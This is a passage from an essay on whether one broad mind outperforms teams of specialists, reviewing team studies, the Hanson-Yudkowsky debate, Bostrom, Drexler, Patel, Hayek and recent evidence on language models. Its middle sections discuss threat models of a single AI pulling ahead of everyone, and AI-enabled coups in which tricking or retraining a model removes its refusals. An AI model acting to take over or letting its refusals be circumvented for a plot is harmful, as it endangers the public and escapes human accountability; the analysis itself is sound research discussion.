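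Depth is more strongly associated with ordinary citations than breadth is. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* examined how citations to a paper related to the author's earlier work, using data on 959 established researchers. Authors whose experience in the paper's subfield was one standard deviation deeper than average had citation scores about 8 percent higher. The same increase in breadth was associated with a gain of about 2 percent, which could easily have been chance. There was no clear sign that depth and breadth worked better together. The two sets of findings can both be right, since a paper can attract many citations without changing the direction of its field.

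Teams of inventors seem to benefit from having at least one member with broad knowledge. Eduardo Melero and Neus Palomeras studied patents in electrical and electronic technology and reported in 2015 that teams with a generalist tended to produce more valuable inventions, particularly when it was uncertain which technologies would work well together. The generalist can partly integrate the specialists' deeper knowledge.

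Inventors with broad knowledge can also avoid some of the burden of knowledge by using older technology. Epstein's example is Gunpei Yokoi of Nintendo, who had done poorly in electronics exams and built the Game Boy from cheap, well-understood parts. This approach works for a toy, but a rocket engine may need knowledge that only a few specialists have.

According to *When Individuals Are More Innovative Than Teams*, how far an invention can be divided is also a key factor in whether teams do better than lone inventors. A lone inventor would probably do relatively well when the parts depend heavily on one another, because a team would have to discuss almost every choice.

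### Putting diverse teams together

People usually choose their own colleagues, so a successful team may be diverse because good people wanted to join it. Boudreau and Kaushik (2024), in *The Grammar of Diverse Knowledge Combination in Teams*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 872 adults to 218 teams of four. The participants' backgrounds ranged from computer science and business to law and nursing. Each team had three weeks to design an information technology product, including its technical structure and a business plan, and a panel of executives scored the results.

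Moderately diverse teams produced the best designs. The strongest teams had two members from one relevant field and two from another, such as two programmers and two designers. A single member from a field had no measurable effect. Boudreau and Kaushik think pairs helped the teams coordinate and make progress quickly, though another possible explanation is that a lone specialist had nobody present who could back up their advice.

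The makeup of the teams explained almost a quarter of the variation in scores. Subgroups within a team accounted for 54 percent of that explained part, or about 13 percent of all the variation. Diversity as such accounted for about 6 percent of the explained part, or 1.5 percent of the total. So how people from different fields worked together mattered most in this experiment, and adding more fields did little. The experiment did not compare the teams with a person who knew both fields and so would not have needed the pairs.

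These teams were new, and other research suggests that diverse teams do better with practice. In *Disruptive Diversity and Recurring Cohesion*, de Vaan, Vedres and Stark examined the teams behind 16,507 video games released between 1979 and 2009. Teams whose members had worked on different styles of game did better than more uniform teams, but only when enough of the members had worked together before. Like the radio builders in the experiments on transactive memory, the members may have needed to learn who was good at what.

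*Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation* (2026) reports more favorable results for diverse teams. Teams that connected previously separate research communities wrote more disruptive papers, apparently because they drew on more disciplines. However, the study did not randomly assign scientists to teams, and its result relies on the same disputed measure.

### Different disciplines, different universities

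In 2005 Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler reported on 62 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation, separating two obstacles that often occur together: working across disciplines and working across universities. Teams with more disciplines reported about as many good results as the others, but teams spread over more universities reported fewer. Close supervision and regular meetings in person reduced this problem.

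This suggests that distance and separate institutions hurt these projects more than differences in expertise did. Researchers at different universities miss hallway conversations and follow different calendars and rules, which a broader education would not change. But the disciplines in one funding program may have been fairly close to one another, and projects that cross universities may take on harder problems. In a later study of 549 research groups, Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues found that large groups gained less from each additional member when their members came from more disciplines or institutions.

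The best combinations may instead come from researchers in one field who publish a solution for readers in a distant field. In 2023, Feng Shi and James Evans examined tens of millions of papers and patents, using a model to predict which topics and sources authors would combine. Papers with combinations the model didn't predict were much more likely to be among the most cited. These combinations arose most often from this kind of publishing and were less typical of people with varied backgrounds or of mixed teams.

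Swanson, an information scientist who wrote for medical readers, fits this pattern well. Such an outsider brings a method from their own field and needs to learn only enough about the new one to see where the method applies. Shi and Evans measured success mainly by citations, so their result doesn't show how many outsiders published surprising findings that were wrong.

### Groups on harder problems

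Several people may do better than one even when they all know the same things. Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 1,200 people, who assigned imaginary students to dormitory rooms. Some pairs of students had to live near each other and others had to live apart, so moving one student could mean having to move several others. The researchers made the problem harder by adding students, rooms and rules.

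Groups did worse on easy versions of the task than their best members would have done alone. On hard versions, they were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one. They tried more solutions, and more varied ones, but a few of the best individuals still found better solutions.

Everyone could see the whole problem and every change to it, so the groups could coordinate with little effort, even on the hard problems, whose extra dependencies might otherwise have favored an individual. No one had a specialty or information the others lacked, so the groups also avoided the hidden profiles that mislead committees. Their efficiency was measured in elapsed time rather than total labor, so it doesn't show that three people were worth three salaries.

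The result doesn't extend to every kind of task. Xinlan Emily Hu, Almaatouq and colleagues later gave 1,231 people 20 different tasks, to do alone or in groups of three or six. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Do Teams Outperform Individuals* reports that the groups ranged from three times worse than the strongest individual to 60 percent better. They did well when someone could quickly show that an answer was right, as in making words from letters. They struggled to write and choose an advertising slogan because they had no agreed way to judge which was best. By that reasoning, adding people to an engineering team should help more with a calculation than with a question of taste or acceptable risk.

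### Who becomes a generalist?

Even a large advantage for broadly experienced people may have nothing to do with breadth. Suppose one comic book creator in ten is exceptionally talented. Publishers offer talented people more kinds of work, so half of them end up working in at least five genres, compared with one in twenty of the others. Out of 1,000 creators:

| | Exceptional | Others | Average value if exceptional comics fetch $20 and others $10 |
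| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five or more genres | 50 | 45 | $15.26 |
| Fewer genres | 50 | 855 | $10.55 |

In this example, the broad creators' comics are worth about 45 percent more, although working in more genres teaches the creators nothing. People who master many fields may also be more curious, work harder, or have the money to study for longer. But some people may drift between fields after failing in each, which would make breadth look less useful than it is.

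Following the same people as they broaden would help, but success may come before breadth, since a hit comic can bring offers from other genres. There may also be few people to follow. Risha and colleagues found that 82 percent of scientists with at least ten papers remained either specialists or generalists, by the study's definition, throughout their careers. They took this as a sign that research style is a personal trait. If so, the generalists probably differed from the specialists in more than the number of fields they knew.

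Researchers can randomly assign people to a team for three weeks but not to ten years of training, so they can't use random assignment to settle whether generalists succeed because they know several fields or because of the kind of people they are. This uncertainty matters when applying the results to a language model, whose breadth comes from the text that developers chose for its training and isn't a sign of the curiosity or drive that may explain part of human generalists' success. A model should share the generalists' advantage if it comes from knowing several fields, but we can infer little from these studies about what a model would gain if the advantage comes mostly from the kind of person who becomes a generalist.

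## Arguments that a machine would gain from holding every field, from 2008

Since 2008, several writers have based their arguments on what software can do that people can't, such as copying itself or passing on a skill without teaching it, rather than on human generalists. They mostly agree that broad knowledge is useful, but disagree about whether it would let one system outdo an economy of specialists and whether it has to be held in one mind.

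### One system against an economy

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, debated on a blog whether a single AI could outgrow everyone else within weeks. In the posts by Hanson and Yudkowsky, the case for a lone winner goes roughly like this:

1. An AI that can improve its own design will use each improvement to find more.
2. AIs with different designs can't easily trade what they have learned. If two of them see an apple for the first time, each stores the idea in its own form, so it is easier for each to learn from examples than to import the other's concept.
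3. Other AIs therefore can't share the leader's improvements, and the leader pulls further ahead.

Hanson rejected the second step. He argued that new technologies usually start with many designs and settle on a few, after which competitors share standards and parts. A capable AI would need a great deal of content as well as a good design, and people who start from scratch rarely beat groups that pool what they have. On this view, the whole economy speeds up together, and no single part of it gets far ahead.

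Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) later set out the conditions for each outcome, including these:

| | One system pulls ahead | Many systems grow together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designs | Too different for AIs to trade what they learn | Similar enough to trade freely |
| Research | Mostly secret | Published or sold |
| Short leads | Grow into large ones | Stay small as others catch up |
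| Very large systems | Act as one | Split into parts with their own goals |

China's economy was then growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by about 3, because China could easily import knowledge that already existed elsewhere. Chimpanzees fell further behind early humans because they could not import the genes that made those humans cleverer.

Language models have proved each position partly right. Developers mostly train a new model on a large amount of text, as Yudkowsky expected, and don't plug in another model's concepts. But most models share one basic design, and they need the large amount of human content that Hanson thought any capable AI would need. Developers can also train one model on another's answers, which is a crude form of the trade that Yudkowsky thought unlikely.

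Yudkowsky's second reason for favoring one mind was that people can exchange ideas only through slow channels such as speech. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against the rest of the world. More than 50,000 people took part, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move and five strong players guiding them. The team played far better than its best members could have done alone, but Kasparov won after four months. Team members had to explain their analysis to one another, and each listener had to work it out again, because they could not copy it directly from one mind to another.

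Kasparov's win has little bearing on whether one mind combines different fields better than a team does, because everyone saw the same board and knew the same game. Yudkowsky also added in a footnote that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's discussions, which further weakens the evidence.

### Where breadth fits among Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, distinguished three ways in which a system could far exceed human ability:

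- Speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organization.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence don't include breadth. A mind with an ordinary specialist's ability in every field would think no faster than a person and be no cleverer within any one field. It would be closest to a collective of specialists who never had to explain anything to one another. Bostrom treats the difference between a collective and a single mind as a matter of degree, because a group whose members were connected closely enough would start to count as one mind.

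Breadth might also contribute to quality if it let a mind see things that specialists could not work out however long they talked. Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome doesn't meet that standard, because two specialists could have found it by sharing what they knew.

Hanson, answering Bostrom on Overcoming Bias in 2014, argued that a system needs thousands of good mental modules to perform well across many tasks, and that there is no one place to improve them all. A small project would have to improve thousands of modules faster than the rest of the world, whose innovators sell their improvements to one another. Industry likewise took thousands of inventions in thousands of places, though someone in the year 1000 who heard it was coming might have imagined a single blacksmith creating it.

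Language models are evidence against part of this argument. Developers improved the models' abilities in law, chemistry and programming together by training larger models on more text, without building a separate module for each field. Hanson's question about rivals still applies, because a method that improves ability in every field at once will work for anyone who can copy it and afford the computers.

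### Drexler's many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) accepted that AI might eventually do everything people can do, but doubted that one all-purpose agent would do it. People want particular services, such as a translation or a spacecraft design, and no single service requires every ability. These services often draw on largely unrelated bodies of knowledge, which people and machines can learn separately and in parallel.

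Drexler's example is a company that needs organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. Someone has to coordinate the four, but that job overlaps only slightly with the daily work in each field. Merging the daily work would bring little benefit, even without human limits on memory and communication. An all-purpose agent would have to reproduce the same division of labor internally, where nobody could inspect it. Drexler concluded that broad systems will mostly coordinate narrower ones, and that the collection will be general because it includes a service that develops new ones.

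This applies Simon's idea of a nearly decomposable system to knowledge. It is convincing for the chemist and the customer relations manager, who can work separately on most days, but less so for the bridge footing, where each specialist's answer changes the other's. The case for one mind therefore depends on how many of a project's dependencies cross between fields.

Drexler's prediction about the form of AI has held up unevenly. In 2019 Drexler found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalize across all human knowledge, but single models now do useful work in a very wide range of fields. Drexler also pointed to a translation program in which different internal "experts" handled different parts of the work. However, the later studies discussed above found that such experts don't correspond to human specialties.

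On the other hand, developers build products in which a general model calls on search engines, calculators and other models. Four years after Drexler's 2019 report, with GPT-4 available, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* still described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. Drexler had never objected to broad knowledge itself. In the 2019 report, he noted that a translation system would do better if it knew psychology, history and chemistry, and could still have translation as its only task.

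Separate systems can also review each other's work independently, which a single mind can't do. Drexler points out that engineers routinely ask for rival proposals and independent reviews, which require reviewers who don't share the designer's mistakes.

### A company made of copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that people pay too much attention to how clever each AI will be and too little to what AIs could do as a group. He assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can and asks how a company staffed entirely by such AI would work.

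The first advantage is that an AI can be copied. A company that had trained one excellent AI engineer could run a million of them, or copy a whole team that worked well together. Because the cost of training is spread over all the copies, it would make sense to give each one the equivalent of a doctorate in every relevant field. Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies could review every change to the code and answer every customer, following a single plan.

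The second is merging. A central AI, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", would send out specialized copies and then absorb what they had learned. It might do this through written summaries, exchanges of the numbers a model computes internally, or edits to its own weights. Patel concludes that there would be almost no miscommunication and a company as large as Google could be much more like the product of a single mind.

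Patel still expects the copies to specialize. Facts take up so little space in a model that a plumbing AI might as well know particle physics, but complex skills and practical know-how probably take up much more. Different copies would therefore share most of their facts but have different skills. Patel's picture is close to Drexler's, except that in Patel's one central mind directs the specialists and learns from them.

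Patel is only 25 percent confident that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. Copying is the more likely part, since companies already run many copies of one model. Merging is harder. If a million copies each sent the center a daily report of 1,000 tokens, the center would receive a billion tokens a day, a thousand times what a context window of one million tokens can hold. The center could add a layer of 1,000 managers who each read 1,000 reports, but each manager would have to compress those reports into the length of one. A detail that nobody recognized as important could be lost as easily as in a human hierarchy.

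Training the central model on the reports would avoid the window's limit, though a model doesn't reliably remember every detail of its training text. Patel also mentions that narrow channels may help, because having to be brief forces the sender to work out what matters.

Easier internal communication should make companies larger, but Patel doesn't think one company would necessarily take over the economy. A company's plans need an outside test of whether they work, and in a market that test is profit and loss. A very large company could gradually stop providing what customers want while its internal measures all looked good. Its shareholders, who would know almost nothing about the business, would also find it hard to supervise AI managers who knew everything about it.

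### What never reaches a single mind

The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a more basic objection to central direction in 1945, in reply to some socialist economists who believed that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. He argued that no single mind is ever "given" the necessary data for a whole society. Much of the relevant knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as which truck is about to travel half empty or which warehouse has spare stock. People on the spot know these things but often can't put them into words, and the information would be out of date by the time they reported it.

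A price is an interface between people who will never meet, so they have much less to report to each other. When milk becomes scarce, its price rises, and a café owner buys less without knowing what happened to the cows.

Hayek was largely describing project context on the scale of a society, so a planner who had mastered every science would still lack it. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens if AI can collect that context.

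Their basic model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés. Either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns one. Nobody can write a contract that covers every effort a manager might make, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat, so managers make the effort only if they expect to share in the results. Two numbers decide which arrangement works better:

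- λ (lambda) measures the gain from coordination. If λ is 2, a manager's extra effort is worth twice as much when headquarters directs both cafés together as when it works with one café.
- α (alpha) measures independence. It is the share of the value of that effort which a manager with one café could get without headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.

Central ownership is certain to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α

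The 3 comes from how the parties divide the proceeds. Each party receives the average of what it would add to the business, taken over every order in which the three could join. Suppose an extra hour of effort is worth $60 when a manager works with headquarters and one café, with λ at 2 and α at 0.2.

1. In a third of the orders the manager joins last. The reward for the extra hour is then the same whoever owns the cafés, so it drops out of the comparison.
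2. In a sixth of the orders the manager joins after headquarters but before the other manager. If headquarters owns both cafés, the hour adds 2 × $60 = $120, and a sixth of that is $20. If the managers own them, it adds $60, and a sixth of that is $10.
3. In half of the orders the manager joins before headquarters. A manager who owns a café can then earn 0.2 × $60 = $12 alone, and half of that is $6. A manager without a café earns nothing.

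The manager's reward is $20 under central ownership and $16 under local ownership, so centralizing gives even the manager a stronger reason to work. The formula agrees, since 2 is more than 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. Changing one assumption at a time can reverse the result:

| λ = 2 in every case | Reward if headquarters owns both | Reward if managers own them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α = 0.2 | $20 | $16 |
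| α = 0.5 | $20 | $25 |
| α = 0.2, but only the manager can use the local knowledge | $10 | $16 |

The condition fails in the second row because 2 is less than 2.5. Central ownership could still be better overall, since in this version of the model it always strengthens headquarters' own incentive to invest.

The last row is Hayek's case. A café is worthless without the knowledge of how to run it for its neighborhood, and managers take that knowledge with them when they leave. Headquarters can't coordinate two cafés when it has only one of the managers, so the doubling disappears. Headquarters now has the same incentive under both arrangements, and local ownership is better however large λ is, as long as managers can achieve anything alone.

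AI restores the first row if it makes local knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several ways it can do this, including reading old records, learning experts' habits from recordings of their work, and finding patterns in sales data that no shopkeeper could see. For example, a local shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive which customers love peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn this from its sales records.

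Headquarters must also be able to process what it receives. With N cafés, of which it can keep track of only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For 21 cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by more than 3.66 if headquarters can follow seven of them, but by only 1.22 if it can follow all 21. A longer context window or a faster model raises K, the number of cafés headquarters can follow.

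The history of retailing fits the model. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a program at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. But most of that rise came before language models existed, and cheaper shipping or bulk buying could also have favored large chains.

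The model is about who should have control, and its headquarters doesn't need to know any more fields than the managers do. It is relevant to broad minds because the value of central control in it depends on passing on project context, which knowing many fields doesn't accomplish by itself. The model also assumes that managers need a reason to make an effort. Copies of an AI might learn about a neighborhood without owning anything, which would remove much of the argument for local ownership. The main remaining question would be whether they can pass on what they learn.

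Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect some decisions to stay local. In some jobs, people read faces and handle rare cases better than machines, although that advantage may shrink. A rover on Mars has to act before a signal from Earth can reach it. Even AIs can't foresee every situation when they make agreements, so those on the spot may need the authority to decide. Privacy and competition laws can block central control, and people may want a human judge to pass sentence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think such cases will cover a shrinking share of the economy if AI and communications keep improving.

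### Fewer people who could say no

A broad system might also give its owner power by replacing people whose cooperation the owner would otherwise need. Coups and secret weapons programs have needed many specialists, any of whom might refuse, reveal the plan or make a mistake. Klaus Fuchs, a physist on the American atomic bomb project, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. In August 1991 the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev included the defense minister and the head of the KGB, but an elite KGB unit balked at storming the Russian parliament.

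Tom Davidson and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI and coups in 2025. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, argues more generally that companies, governments and armies have always depended on people who could leave, and that an institution fails if enough of them leave. If machines do the work, power may rest with the leaders alone. A commander of fully automated forces could seize control without persuading any soldiers.

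Suppose a plot needs 50 people and each has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. If an AI replaces 45 of them, that chance rises to 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent. The numbers are invented, and real plotters choose people they trust, but involving fewer people clearly helps a plot that depends on secrecy.

However, 50 obedient specialist systems could replace the same people as one broad system, so most of the danger comes from automation rather than breadth. Drexler likewise warned that separate AI services could empower people with bad intentions. Breadth adds to the danger mainly by making the replacements easier to obtain, since plotters need access to only one model and don't have to know which experts they are missing.

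An AI model that recognized the plot could also refuse to help with any part of it, which would stop the plotters more reliably than a few nervous colleagues would. But copies of one model tend to make the same decision, so tricking the model or retraining it to obey could remove all the refusals at once, whereas a plotter has to win over 50 people one at a time.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also worry about legal forms of power. Large firms can lobby more effectively, and firms whose AI systems choose what people read can influence public debate. They think the danger depends less on centralization itself than on whether anyone can hold the powerful to account.

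### Materials, rivals and the inside of a large mind

Plotters who replaced their scientists with an AI that knew every field would still need materials, buildings, and people or robots to pour concrete, enrich uranium or hold a city, and suppliers or neighbors might notice. Yudkowsky accepted that a fast mind would spend much of its time waiting for the physical world, but he expected it to look for quicker tools, such as proteins made to order, so that the delay would seem short to people outside. His reply depends on how soon such tools exist, which can't be settled by thinking alone.

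A model's advantage over teams of unaided people could also be worth little against opponents with a similar model, and Drexler expected AI to help detect and defend against attackers as well as equip them. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes civilization as a superintelligence because it already combines the abilities of many people and institutions to solve problems. It recommends adding AIs to that system rather than building one AI to rule over it. This is more a goal than a prediction, since a system of many minds lasts only if none of them can overpower the rest.

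A very large AI might have to become a society of minds anyway. Hanson, as quoted in the LessWrong post *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, argued that a single system able to overtake the world would have to manage "now-enormous internal coordination problems". Yudkowsky doubted that its parts would come into conflict, because the cells of a brain and the members of an insect colony share their genes and don't seem to have the conflicts that groups of people do. His argument addresses competing goals, but the parts would still have to give one another the project context that each lacked.

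## A language model in place of missing specialists, from 2023

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Drexler argued about machines that nobody had built. By 2023, language models knew enough about most fields for researchers to test the more modest idea that a model can make up for missing colleagues. In several experiments with office workers it could, as long as the person using it could tell a good answer from a bad one. It is harder to test whether a model also finds connections between fields that specialists have missed, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics in 2026.

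### What an exam in every field measures

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, which specialists wrote to be too hard for the models of the time. When Phan and colleagues published it in early 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent when allowed to use tools.

That is strong evidence of broad expertise, but little evidence of an ability to combine fields. A panel of specialists who had never met could score 100 percent if each answered only the questions in their own subject. One question might be how far a footing on sand settles under a given load, and another how a bridge's weight divides among its columns. A model could get both right but fail to account for the fact that, on a real bridge, uneven settlement changes how the weight divides.

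### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble hosted a more direct test between May and July 2024. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in the journal *Organization Science*, describes how 791 of the company's professionals spent a day developing ideas that their business units needed, such as new products or packaging. Some worked in research and development and the others in commercial jobs. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair with one person from each group, and with or without a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Experts scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had produced it.

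| Who developed the idea | Gain in average quality, in standard deviations | Chance of a top-10% proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person without AI | – | 5.8% |
| A pair without AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| A pair with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

A gain of 0.37 standard deviations is about 10 percent of the average score, so these effects are modest. People working alone with AI did at least as well as pairs without it, and took one person-day instead of two. Giving AI to a pair raised its score by another 0.15 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance.

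The researchers also had each proposal rated from 1 to 7 for how technical it was. Without AI, research staff working alone leaned toward technical ideas and commercial staff toward market-oriented ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. Pairs without AI tended to fall on one side or the other, perhaps because one member's view prevailed, while pairs with AI were spread more evenly. (The tendency among pairs was slight. The statistic the researchers used was 0.564 for pairs without AI, and a perfectly even spread gives 0.555.)

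Proposals that leaned toward one specialty scored about as well as balanced ones, so balancing them with the missing specialty probably isn't how the model improved the AI users' ideas. The experiment also had no pairs from the same side of the company, so it can't show whether a partner helped by knowing another field or just by being a second person.

The results for employees who rarely worked on new products are better evidence that the model supplied expertise people lacked. For them, having a partner raised the score by only 0.02 standard deviations, while working alone with AI raised it by 0.32. Among people who did this work regularly, the figures were 0.31 and 0.43. The model apparently contributed more than an inexperienced partner, who added little. These subgroups are small, though, and the estimate for inexperienced pairs is especially rough.

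Human partners may still matter for exceptional ideas. Pairs with AI were nearly twice as likely as individuals with AI to produce a proposal in the top tenth, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People without AI were better at choosing among their own ideas. Everyone had to come up with five ideas and develop one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with 37 percent for people using AI and the 20 percent expected from picking at random. AI users still ended up with better proposals because their ideas were better on average.

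A day spent on early ideas is a favorable setting for a model. Nobody had to manufacture anything, so the participants had discovered few dependencies. The pairs had mostly never worked together and met only online, so they had no transactive memory to draw on. The participants already knew what their business units needed, so they supplied the project context and the model only had to supply expertise. Many of them kept more than three-quarters of the model's sentences in their final proposals. The experiment didn't test the model without a person, which would have been a useful comparison.

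### When the user can't judge the answer

Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, looked at people further from the work they were asked to do. They asked 78 employees of IG, a British online trading company, to plan and then write an article for the company's website. Twelve were web analysts who wrote such articles regularly, 26 were marketing specialists who didn't, and 40 were software developers and data scientists. Some received help from the company's own AI tool. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives their average scores out of 5:

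| | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

AI closed the gap in planning between the analysts and both groups of specialists. In writing, it brought the marketing specialists level with the analysts, but the technology specialists scored about 3.4 with or without it.

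The technology specialists' editing seems to be the explanation. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that they treated the articles like technical documentation. They cut the drafts below the length that search engines favor and removed the marketing language and the invitations to open an account or read more. One data scientist admitted to adding "random stuff" to make an article sound more like marketing.

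If their edits made the drafts worse, the model's unedited draft might have scored higher than the person and the model together. The "wall" would then limit what a person can get out of a model, but not what a model can do alone. Harvard Business Review adds that many of the technology specialists simply pasted in the model's text, which counts somewhat against this reading. The groups are also very small. With 12 analysts divided between two conditions, one or two weak writers could shift an average noticeably.

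*Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) reports that writing took 22 minutes with AI and 87 without. So AI may have helped even the technology specialists, if a company would accept a slightly worse article in a quarter of the time.

An earlier experiment shows a more serious risk of relying on a model for expertise. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* tested how GPT-4 affected the work of 758 people at Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm, in 2023. AI helped with many tasks, but the researchers also designed one that the model tended to get wrong, in which consultants had to interpret a company's figures using interviews with its managers. MIT Sloan reports that consultants with AI did 13 percentage points worse on this task than those without it, and 24 points worse if they had also received an introduction to using the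 model. Yet the consultants with AI wrote better justifications, even when their recommendations were wrong.

Today's models would probably manage that task. But some tasks will always be just too hard for the current model, and a user without the relevant expertise has no good way to tell which ones.

Perhaps for this reason, people who use AI don't necessarily stop talking to their colleagues. *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, a field experiment, found the effect stated in its title and suggests that the tools free up time for collaboration and make each person more useful to others as a source of knowledge.

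### Physicians who couldn't consult

Medicine has more specialties than most professions, and a hard case may pass through several of them. In 2025 Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an exercise for comparing its AI system with physicians:

1. The physician or system reads a short description of the patient.
2. It asks questions or orders tests, each at a realistic price. A program that holds the full case file answers.
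3. It decides when it knows enough and gives a diagnosis.

In Microsoft's system, one language model played five physicians, one of whom was assigned to argue against the leading diagnosis. With OpenAI's o3 model, the system diagnosed up to 85.5 percent of cases correctly. Twenty-one American and British physicians averaged 20 percent on a subset of the cases.

The physicians weren't allowed to consult colleagues or look anything up. All of them were generalists, and in practice they would have sent many of these patients to a specialist. The study therefore compares one broad system with individual general practitioners and hospital generalists. A hospital's combined staff would presumably have done much better than 20 percent, but we can't tell from this study whether they would have reached 85 percent.

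One model had the breadth to do well across all the specialties in the journal's cases, which no single physician could have mastered. The o3 model scored about 79 percent without the imaginary panel, so most of the benefit came from what the model knew. But the program that held the case file gave complete and accurate answers to whoever asked, which removed much of the work of gathering project context. In practice, a patient may forget a symptom, and a test result may be in another clinic's records.

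### Why models hadn't connected what they had read

If models have a specialist's knowledge of every field, they should be well placed to make many discoveries like Swanson's about fish oil. Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a 2023 interview why this hadn't happened. Patel argued that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized so much would notice when two facts from different places together suggested a cure.

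One possible answer is that people who know both facts often miss the connection too. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen gave a more specific answer in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). A person's mind keeps wandering over old problems in the shower or on a walk, and now and then it hits on a connection. A language model computes only when someone gives it a task, and it doesn't go on learning from what it thinks of. Gwern proposed giving models something like daydreams:

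1. A program picks two concepts at random from what the model knows.
2. The model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. A second model judges whether the connection is new and useful, and throws most of them away.
4. The survivors go into a memory, where later daydreams can build on them, or into the training of the next model.

Gwern expected nearly all of this effort to be wasted, and thought original ideas might require that waste. In a made-up example, the model searches a million concepts, which form about 500 billion pairs. At 1,000 tokens per pair and a dollar per million tokens, the whole search would cost $500 million, which a large company could afford.

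Judging the ideas is a bigger problem. Suppose one pair in a million is worth pursuing, which makes 500,000 good ideas. Suppose the judge recognizes 90 percent of the good ideas and wrongly accepts only one in 1,000 of the bad ones. It accepts 450,000 good ideas and about 500 million bad ones, so fewer than one in 1,000 accepted ideas is good. In medicine, researchers would have to run trials to find the good ones. Broad knowledge makes it easy to generate ideas, but it is worth much more in a field with a cheap and reliable way to reject bad ones.

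### Did the 2026 proofs join distant fields?

Mathematics has such a way, because a computer can check each step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and reject a wrong argument however persuasive it sounds. In the fall of 2026, AI systems proved several famous conjectures. Mathematicians' comments on the proofs give some idea of whether the systems succeeded because of their breadth.

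The clearest case for using a language model in place of missing specialists is the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis that OpenAI released on October 6. The full Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, sets a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread, and the quasi version sets a looser one. Mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts, but according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), it used hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof relies partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered, so even the people who knew those techniques best had not seen what else they could be combined with.

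The full hypothesis fell six weeks later, to the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument roughly as follows:

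1. Number theory supplies a bound on certain sums over the prime numbers. This is the hard part, and it draws on several advanced subjects, including automorphic forms (functions with a great deal of symmetry) and Galois representations (which describe the symmetries of equations).
2. Analysis, the branch of mathematics that grew out of calculus, shows that a violation of the hypothesis on one side would break the bound.
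3. A known symmetry rules out violations on the other side too.

The analysis needs only the bound, regardless of how anyone obtained it, and this connection between the parts is well understood. So the difficult part was combining subjects within number theory that are far apart for most specialists, though they belong to one branch of mathematics.

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tried to measure how widely the proof draws on different fields of mathematics. He had often heard mathematicians, including Terence Tao, say that proofs found with AI range over more areas than human ones. With Claude's help, he sorted published mathematics into 35 fields and traced which fields five proofs used, two found with AI and three by people. The Riemann proof used 12 fields, and 29 percent of the links between its steps joined two different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five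 proofs.

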